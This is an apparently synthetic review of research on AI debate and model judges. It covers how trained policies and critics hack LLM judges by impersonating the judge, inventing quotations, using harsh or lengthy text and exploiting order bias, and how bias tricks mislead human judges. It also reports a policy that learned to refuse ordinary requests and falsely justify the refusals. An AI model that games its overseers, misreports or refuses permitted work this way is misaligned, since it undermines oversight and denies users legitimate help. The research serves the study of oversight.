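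The baseline policy learned to insert commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the solver still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge.

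Tricks that exploit the judge spread easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained the policy on the correct answers, it earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was far smaller when they trained it on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, so a policy that learns to exploit the judge on a few problems may do so on all of them.

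Debate may have been stable partly because training was slower. The researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its baseline value. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, so it may have had less opportunity to learn to hack. However, when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training, neither seemed to improve much after the first 40% of the steps, and accuracy held up after that. A baseline at the same lower learning rate would help show how much the critic contributed.

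Simpler changes to the baseline did not help. The policy learned to hack the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, as is common in RLAIF. Asking the solver to write in short numbered steps also made things worse.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic also hacked the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because Flash Lite favoured longer text. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them, and training was stable under all three. They concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

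The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. It also addresses only one known weakness of this judge, a preference for length. Many model judges share that preference, so the same limit might work for them too, but a judge with a different weakness would need a different restriction. A developer would first have to discover that weakness, possibly without an answer key.

The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer, but this did not keep it honest. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because every vote for the solver reduced its reward. A different prompt, which told it to make the strongest possible case against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

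The researchers also tested whether rewarding the critic for helping the judge would improve its performance. They gave it a fixed set of solutions and used the answer key to set its reward. The critic learned to classify the solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting Flash Lite to reach the correct verdict. It could evidently recognise many errors that it struggled to get this judge to accept. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Either problem could be more or less severe with another judge.

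### A weakened version of the same judge

In another experiment, the researchers weakened Flash Lite by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge sooner than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the criticism helped more. With this rebuttal, training with the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a single criticism. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge.

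The debates were not very honest. In the version without a rebuttal, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily persuaded. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. The rebuttal seems to have helped because each player countered the other's exaggerations, not because either argued more honestly.

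Weakening Flash Lite is the closest the study comes to testing a different judge, since Flash Lite was the judge in every experiment, including those in the appendices. The weakened judge could reason less, but it had the same training and probably many of the same preferences. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and policy share similar architectures and training data, and that a person overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. They reply that earlier models may in practice judge later ones, but that is no reason to expect the same results with an unrelated model or a person.

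The accuracy figures come from an answer key, so the judge's bias doesn't distort them. But the judge's verdicts shaped the debaters' policy at every step of training. Testing another judge would also take more work than in a study of finished debates, because researchers would have to repeat the training and could not just show the old transcripts to the new judge.

### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

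Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment whose main judge came from another family. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics problems, and Llama 3.1 8B judged the debates. In a second set of runs, Qwen3-30B was also the judge.

The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than training without a critic but not as well as training on the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, all methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already classify almost every solution correctly. Each condition had only one run, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence.

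The critic nevertheless learned to exploit both judges by condemning every solution in harsh, emotional language. After about 50 steps, the Llama judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. The Qwen judge did the same, but more gradually. The critic spoke last and faced no penalty for false accusations. It could also write several times the 150 words allowed in the Gemini experiment.

The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average, so training still favors correct solutions. Hacking by the solver is more damaging because wrong solutions can then earn as much as correct ones. Similarly, when the researchers in the Gemini experiment told the critic to mislead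 the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy improved about as much as before.

Critics learned to exploit a Gemini judge, a Llama judge and a Qwen judge, two of which were related to their critics. This suggests that the problem comes mainly from rewarding critics for winning. Critics exploited the Llama judge faster, but it was also the weaker of the two judges in that experiment, so this is not evidence that unrelated judges are more vulnerable.

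### Does the critic need training?

Training a critic makes debate slower and harder to stabilise, but Kenton and colleagues concluded that it was essential. In their preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that also published in 2026, found little benefit from optimising the critic.

Its researchers imitated training by selecting from a large pool of answers, a method called best-of-$n$. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool has $N$ solutions, the chance of choosing the one ranked $r$ from the bottom is

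$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N=50$, the top-ranked solution has a 2% chance of being selected when $n=1$ and an 18% chance when $n=10$. Increasing $n$ therefore acts like stronger training towards whatever the judge rewards. The researchers could also apply this pressure to the critic separately, by favouring the criticisms that lowered the solver's score the most.

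On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Selecting the strongest criticisms made no detectable further difference. A rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

The three judges were Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models, so none came from Claude's developer. A critic can evidently protect an unrelated judge from some hacking. The experiment had no Claude judge, so it can't show whether a related judge would have needed more protection or less.

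The two studies may disagree because best-of-$n$ applies much less optimisation pressure than training. It can choose only from answers the model already produces, and it can't carry a trick from one problem to the next. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may become useful only once the solver has learned to get past an ordinary critic. Neither study settles the question, because Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 problems and Kenton and colleagues give few details of their tests with an untrained critic.

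### The judge's ability or the gap between the models

Kenton and colleagues argue that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their experiment with a weakened judge can't show whether the gap between them is the cause, because weakening a judge both reduces its ability and widens the gap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by pairing different policies and judges.

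The models were much smaller and there was no critic. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on school mathematics problems. They faced eight judges in 12 pairings. Wang measured hacking with the fooled fraction,

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0},$$

where $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $f_0$ is that share before training. A value of 0 means that the judge is no worse than when it started, and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer.

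The fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps for a judge with 3 billion parameters, compared with about 90 steps for a judge with 7 billion. This difference is hard to explain by the size gap between judge and policy alone, because the gap was slightly larger for the 3-billion judge. It was about six times the size of the smaller policy, while the 7-billion judge was about five times the size of the larger one.

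The next table shows the results for the smaller policy with seven judges. Starting ability is the chance, before training, that the judge scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one.

| Judge | Starting ability | Wrong answers accepted at first | After 100–150 steps | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
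| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |

The largest Qwen judge was fooled least, even though it came from the same family as the policy. It was also the best judge at the start, so this doesn't mean that related judges are safer. Comparing judges with similar starting ability is fairer. Among the three that started between 0.82 and 0.85, the unrelated Llama judge was fooled less than the Qwen judge, and the unrelated OLMo judge was fooled slightly more. The three weakest judges show the same pattern.

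Across all 12 pairings, judges with higher starting ability were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. With so few pairings, Wang could not show that ability predicted hacking better than the gap did. Only one judge was smaller than the policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy, so the study provides little evidence about the weak judges that matter most for oversight. All the judges answered yes or no immediately, whereas Flash Lite normally reasoned first.

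### Do learned exploits work on other judges?

A developer can catch an exploit that fools only the training judge by checking outputs with a second judge. An exploit that fools many judges is harder to notice and may raise a model's benchmark scores. Three studies tested whether exploits of one judge also work on others, and all used policies that faced no critic during training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that the exploits a policy learns can depend on how its judge was trained. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score a large set of answers and trained small Qwen3 judges to give the same scores. Some judges learned only the scores, while others also learned to imitate the reasoning gpt-oss wrote before each score. The researchers then used the small judges to train policies.

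Policies trained with the score-only judges earned nearly full marks from those judges but lower and lower marks from gpt-oss. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high marks from gpt-oss too. When the researchers read the answers of one such policy, a Llama model, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and falsely claim that its refusals were justified. Its answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a separate benchmark.

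Imitating gpt-oss's reasoning seems to have been crucial for producing exploits that carried over. When the researchers taught judges to reason without imitating gpt-oss, policies trained against those judges did well only with the judge used in training. General agreement with gpt-oss doesn't explain the difference. A score-only judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss slightly more closely (87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement) than a 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated its reasoning (85.9), yet only training against the smaller judge produced exploits that carried over.

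The Qwen judge probably picked up weaknesses from gpt-oss along with its reasoning. Its base model is from a different family, but its training made it partly a descendant of gpt-oss. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so the other two judges that the exploit fooled share a developer. Liu and colleagues did not report whether the exploit would also fool a Claude or Gemini judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested judges from more families. A Qwen3-4B model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% of all its answers were correct. Zhou kept accuracy this low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When it could reason, it was usually right, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed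 the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest on tasks that the model often gets wrong.

Other judges then assessed the same policy's answers from before and after training. The last column applies Wang's fooled fraction to these figures:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
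| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

The Llama judge was much less vulnerable to the exploits than the Qwen judges, but the Gemma judge was about as vulnerable as they were. Exploits also transferred from Gemma to Qwen. When Zhou trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts, three of five runs led to hacking. A Qwen judge assessed two of those three, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to more than 60%.

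Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it to a limited extent, with a fooled fraction between 0.07 and 0.36. This difference may be because a better judge rejects the more obvious mistakes, so the policy learns to make ones that also convince other judges.

In Zhou's tests, how a judge reached its verdict mattered more than its family. When told to recompute the answer before judging, Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%. The same change reduced the Llama judge's rate to 3.5%. However, Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems on its own. On programming problems, writing its own solution first made a smaller Qwen judge easier to fool, because most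 of its solutions were wrong. The method therefore works best on problems the judge can already solve, while debate is meant for problems it can't.

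## Human and model judges compared on debates

The judges in those training experiments were all language models. Finding out whether people would fall for the same tricks requires showing debates to both kinds of judge, which Carro and colleagues did in October 2026. They concluded that debate corrects people's judgments but does little for weaker models, though their figures support a more qualified conclusion.

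### Ten technologies and two copies of Claude

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about: supersonic aircraft, 3D printing of organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image versions of biological molecules, embryo models grown without sperm or egg, exascale supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. For each topic they wrote one pair of opposing general statements and ten pairs of specific ones. No outside expert checked the statements.

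One general pair is about whether anyone has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. A matching specific pair is about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to believe the second version.

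Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, each arguing for one of the two specific statements. Each turn could be at most 100 words, and neither copy could concede. Each judge picked a statement before and after reading the debate, and the first pick serves as the baseline.

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They asked each person which general statement they believed, and where one camp was too large they dropped some responses at random. About half of the people who remained held the wrong general belief. In the consultancy condition, 80 people questioned a single adviser. In the main debate condition, 92 people read a debate and answered the same question again, while another 89 read a debate and then answered a question about a different subtopic. A further 127 people judged a debate and then discussed it with one another,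 and 105 did so with two language models. (These groups add up to 493, slightly fewer than the 507 the paper reports.)

### A gain from a low start

In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched from right to wrong. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet these participants' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than the debate produced.

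The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate, because this group started unusually low, while the other groups all began at 50% to 52%. With 92 people, the final figure of 57.6% is also too close to 50% to rule out guessing. A better estimate includes the people in the two discussion groups, who also judged a debate alone before they talked to anyone. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points is smaller but better supported, since 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 changed a right answer to a wrong one.

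In the main group, accuracy rose most among people who began with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, though they were still wrong more often than right. Among those who began with the right belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant by itself.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people who answered questions on a different subtopic reached 58.4% accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, since the questions before and after the debate were different and the final accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

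### Models had less to gain

The five commercial models answered at least 84% of the questions correctly without any instruction about what to believe. The table compares them with people. Its last two columns are calculated from the switching rates that Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
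| People, main debate group | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, all who judged a debate alone | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
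| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

GPT-5.2 made better use of the debates than people did, correcting a larger share of its wrong answers and abandoning almost none of its right ones. Its gain looks small only because it had few wrong answers to correct. It was the only model in the table whose change was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.044). Even this result is uncertain, because each model judged nearly every debate twice, with the arguments in a different order each time, and the test counts these as separate judgments.

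Whether a debate raises or lowers a judge's accuracy depends heavily on where the judge starts. Suppose a judge begins with accuracy $a$, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $d$ of its right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-d)+(1-a)c,$$

which is an improvement only if $a<c/(c+d)$. For all the people who judged a debate alone, this threshold is about 69%. For Claude Sonnet 4 it is about 63%. People started below their threshold and improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 started above its own and got worse. If people had started at 85.3% and changed their minds at the same rates, their accuracy would have dropped to about 77%. People who knew that much would probably be harder to talk out of a right answer, so this is an illustration and not a prediction. But a gain for people and a loss for a model are not enough to establish that people are better at judging debates.

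All five commercial models also had a final accuracy at least 20 points higher than people's. For a developer choosing a permanent overseer, final accuracy matters more than improvement. But much of the models' lead probably came from training on the relevant facts, which would not help with a question that nobody has yet answered.

The conclusion about weaker models fits the three small open models best. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, although only Gemma's fall was significant. Much of the loss came from a preference for whichever argument appeared first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second, compared with 67.7% and 27.3% for Gemma. A judge this sensitive to order learns little from what the debaters say. Most people would presumably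 learn more, though Carro and colleagues do not report how order affected the human judges.

Older evidence also suggests that room to improve matters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about stories that the judges could not read, so neither people nor models could simply know the answer:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
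|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human and model judges. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for models, possibly because people asked the adviser better questions. Khan and colleagues had also selected the human judges, keeping 21 of the 30 they recruited based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

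Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that their own results differ because debate may help most when it gives a judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

### Planted beliefs

To reproduce the split in people's beliefs, Carro and colleagues also ran the models with an instruction to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. This lowered their average starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%, leaving room to improve. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%). It made no significant difference for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Without the instruction, only one model had gained from debate, and it was one of these last three.

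Some of the averages combine large changes in opposite directions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 86.4% to 99.5% when its belief was right, but lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% when its belief was wrong. People with wrong beliefs, by contrast, moved towards the truth.

A planted belief differs greatly from a real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 91.8% of the time with no instruction and 3.5% of the time when instructed to hold the wrong belief. It still had the facts, but was following an instruction to answer as someone who did not accept them. The same prompt included an instruction to change view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its wrong answer may have found the argument convincing and still stayed in character. Answers also matched planted beliefs more often than real ones. Before the debate, 87% of the models' specific answers matched the planted belief,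 while 67% of people's matched the beliefs they actually held.

For the three open models, the researchers also changed the internal activations to push the model towards a persona, such as an astronomer or someone with a fear of flying. Used alone, this affected the models' answers much less than a written instruction did. Debate did not significantly improve any of the three models under any of these methods.

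Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that role-play can make a model judge more accurate. They gave the judge the backgrounds and opinions of real people, and also measured how often its verdicts matched those people's.

### One relative among eight judges

Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge related to the debaters, may have shared a blind spot with them, or it may easily give up correct answers no matter who argues against them. Consultancy also lowered its accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, but the consultant was Claude Opus 4.5 too, so that result fits both explanations. Gemma, which is unrelated to Claude, lost far more accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.

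Having two copies of a GPT model debate the same questions before the same judges would test whether model family is the cause. If it is, Claude Sonnet 4 should judge these debates better and GPT-5.2 should judge them worse. If Claude Sonnet 4 does just as badly, the problem lies with that judge.

### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o debate 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. They could question the debaters between rounds.

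Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). However, all 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited back 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised, which could account for part of the difference.

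After a debate, model judges were about as accurate as human judges. GPT-4o scored 69.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from another developer, scored 70.7%. The debaters were also GPT-4o, but this gave the GPT-4o judge no visible advantage.

These accuracy figures alone don't show that a model could replace the human judges. When the researchers showed a model the same debates, it reached the same verdict as the person only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree on 58% of true-or-false questions by chance, so the error consistency between the model and the person is only $(0.679-0.58)/(1-0.58)\approx 0.24$.

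These figures also imply that the model made fewer than half of the mistakes that people made, along with others that people did not make. An experimenter who used it in place of human judges would estimate their accuracy roughly correctly but would often get their verdict on a particular debate wrong. A debater trained against the model would learn to exploit its mistakes, many of which people do not share.

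Giving GPT-4o a persona with the age, politics and COVID-19 opinions of a real participant raised its accuracy on these claims to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona, and to 77.3% when they did not. Its agreement with that participant was no better than before, at 66.1%.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the model experiments with 184 claims about climate change. Debate again protected the judges from misleading arguments better than consultancy did. No people judged these claims, so the study cannot show whether human and model results are also similar on this subject.

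### How people can be misled

Human judges have serious weaknesses too. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of these sessions. The share was 40% among judges with mainstream views.

An opponent can expose a misleading argument, but the judge may still be persuaded by it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers left one side's arguments unchanged and rewrote the other's using one of four tricks: fixing the reader's attention on an early piece of information, adding logical fallacies, using technical jargon, or making the text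 longer. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a bonus for naming the culprit.

On average, a trick raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the trick from one debater to the other would therefore lower the first debater's chance by about 17 points. Estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own, so it is unclear which tricks work best.

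Only 30% of people could tell which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48% against 63%), so training judges to recognise such tricks might help. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to concentrate on evidence might also help, but the people who mentioned it may have been more careful readers.

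People named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, similar to the one in language models. Their design cannot establish that, because the order was fixed for each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in only two of the four stories, and those two may have been easier to solve.

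The researchers also used models to select the debates. Six models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side with the trick and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore describe tricks that had already worked on a model. This is useful evidence that such tricks can also work on people, but the method would have discarded any trick that fooled people without making any of the six models switch sides. A developer who used model judges to look for weaknesses in human judgment would miss those tricks too.

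The debaters used these tricks because the researchers told them to, not because they had learned them through training. Training against human judges would reward any trick that worked, just as training against model judges led to judge hacking.

### Agreement on ordinary cases

Before replacing human judges with a model, developers usually check how often its verdicts match those of people. High agreement is reassuring only if the model will later judge the same kind of cases. Suppose people choose the safer answer in each of 1,000 pairs, and in 900 pairs they choose the one that begins with an apology, because models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. A judge that always picks the apology will agree with people 90% of the time without assessing safety. If a model then learns to put an apology before harmful instructions, the judge will approve them.

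In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed that real judges behave somewhat like this. They collected human verdicts on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and compared them with the verdicts of 11 models from five developers. They also gave each judge two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start, so the correct verdict was a tie. The last column below shows how much more often the judge preferred the copy with the apology than the one without.

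| Judge | Agreement with people | Net preference for the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 points |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 points |
| Command R | 62% | −49 points |

The judge that agreed most with people was easily misled by an apology. Command R Plus and Command R tied for the least agreement, but apologies barely affected Command R Plus, while Command R was strongly biased against them. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people would not have learned whether apologies would bias it.

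This test may overstate how well Command R Plus judges. A judge that often answers "tie" will do well when every correct answer is a tie, and may agree less with people for the same reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also work for Cohere, which makes Command R Plus. In a more realistic test, they compared answers from two different models and added apologies to one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 1 point with Command R Plus. The order of the answers still affected Command R Plus's judgments by 13 points, so a judge that resists one superficial feature may be vulnerable to another.

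These tests used pairs of answers, not debates. In a debate, an opponent could point out that an apology doesn't make harmful instructions safer, but the judge would still have to act on the objection. As in the theorem for noisy judgement, the worst case matters more than the average.

Even on ordinary cases, whether model judges agree with people depends on how agreement is measured. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches in much the same order as people did, but gave lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, only about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Such a judge could replace people fairly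 well for choosing the better of two speeches, but would be a poor replacement if training rewarded every speech that scored at least 3.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had five of the best model judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1. All five rated them above the human experts' speeches. But the researchers had no human ratings of the new speeches, and their evidence that the judges agreed with people came only from much older and mostly weaker material.

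A more useful check would compare each verdict from people and models on the same debates, and would include debates in which one side had trained to mislead the judge. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so this comparison is already possible for their ten topics. Their debaters followed written instructions and had not trained against any judge, so including debaters trained to mislead would require new debates.

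## Panels of judges from several model families

Some weaknesses of single judges are specific to one model or family. The obvious remedy is to have models from several developers judge the same work and combine their verdicts. Such a panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each miss 10% of the faults in a model's work, and the panel flags a fault whenever at least one judge does. If the judges miss faults independently, the panel misses only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of them. Now suppose that half of each judge's misses are faults that none of the three can detect. Those shared misses are 5% of all faults, and the panel misses about 5.01% in total because it catches nearly all the others. This is half the miss rate of a single judge, whereas independent judges would cut it a hundredfold. Adding more judges with the same blind spots would barely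 reduce it further.

Acting on any single alarm also increases false rejections. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound work, at least one of three independent judges will reject 27% of it. Researchers therefore usually take a majority vote. With a vote, three independent judges would miss 2.8% of the faults, and three judges with the shared blind spot would miss 5.8%.

### Asking one model several times

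The simplest panel consists of repeated votes from one model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested such panels in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit of judge reliability. On a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, the estimated correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

Their statistical model gives each question its own probability $q$ that the judge will get it right. When errors are highly correlated, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 on most questions, so the judge repeats the same verdict. The chance that a majority of three votes is right is the average of $3q^2-2q^3$ over all questions. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time if errors are independent, 80.5% if their correlation is 0.7, and 80.0% if it is 0.95.

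The real panels behaved much like this. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while the corrected predictions were typically off by less than one. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

These correlations measure how consistently a model repeats itself, so they don't directly show whether models from different families err together. But Yang and colleagues also tested panels that combined different models, and these were still less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent.

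### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how independent the judges on a mixed panel are of one another. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

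The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To see what this means for a panel, suppose $k$ judges each have an error rate $\varepsilon$ and the correlation between any two is $\phi$. From one question to the next, the share of judges who are wrong has a variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\phi\big].$$

For $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

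$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

At this correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent judges.

Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks. The last column of the table gives the accuracy the panel should have reached if its members had the same error rates but erred independently.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
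|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with its best member is a little unfair, because a developer needs an answer key to know which member is best. On the first task, the judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random, a real but small gain for nine times the work.

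Mixing families did little to make the judges' errors independent. The average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the full panel.

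The difficulty of the questions explains only part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a pair, rather than inferring it from the models' own mistakes. On the first task, allowing for three levels of difficulty explained 7% of the gap, and allowing for ten explained 13.5%. On the other datasets, ten levels explained up to about a third.

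All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges all gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them. A developer who treated agreement among the seven families as near proof would have been wrong about one time in eleven.

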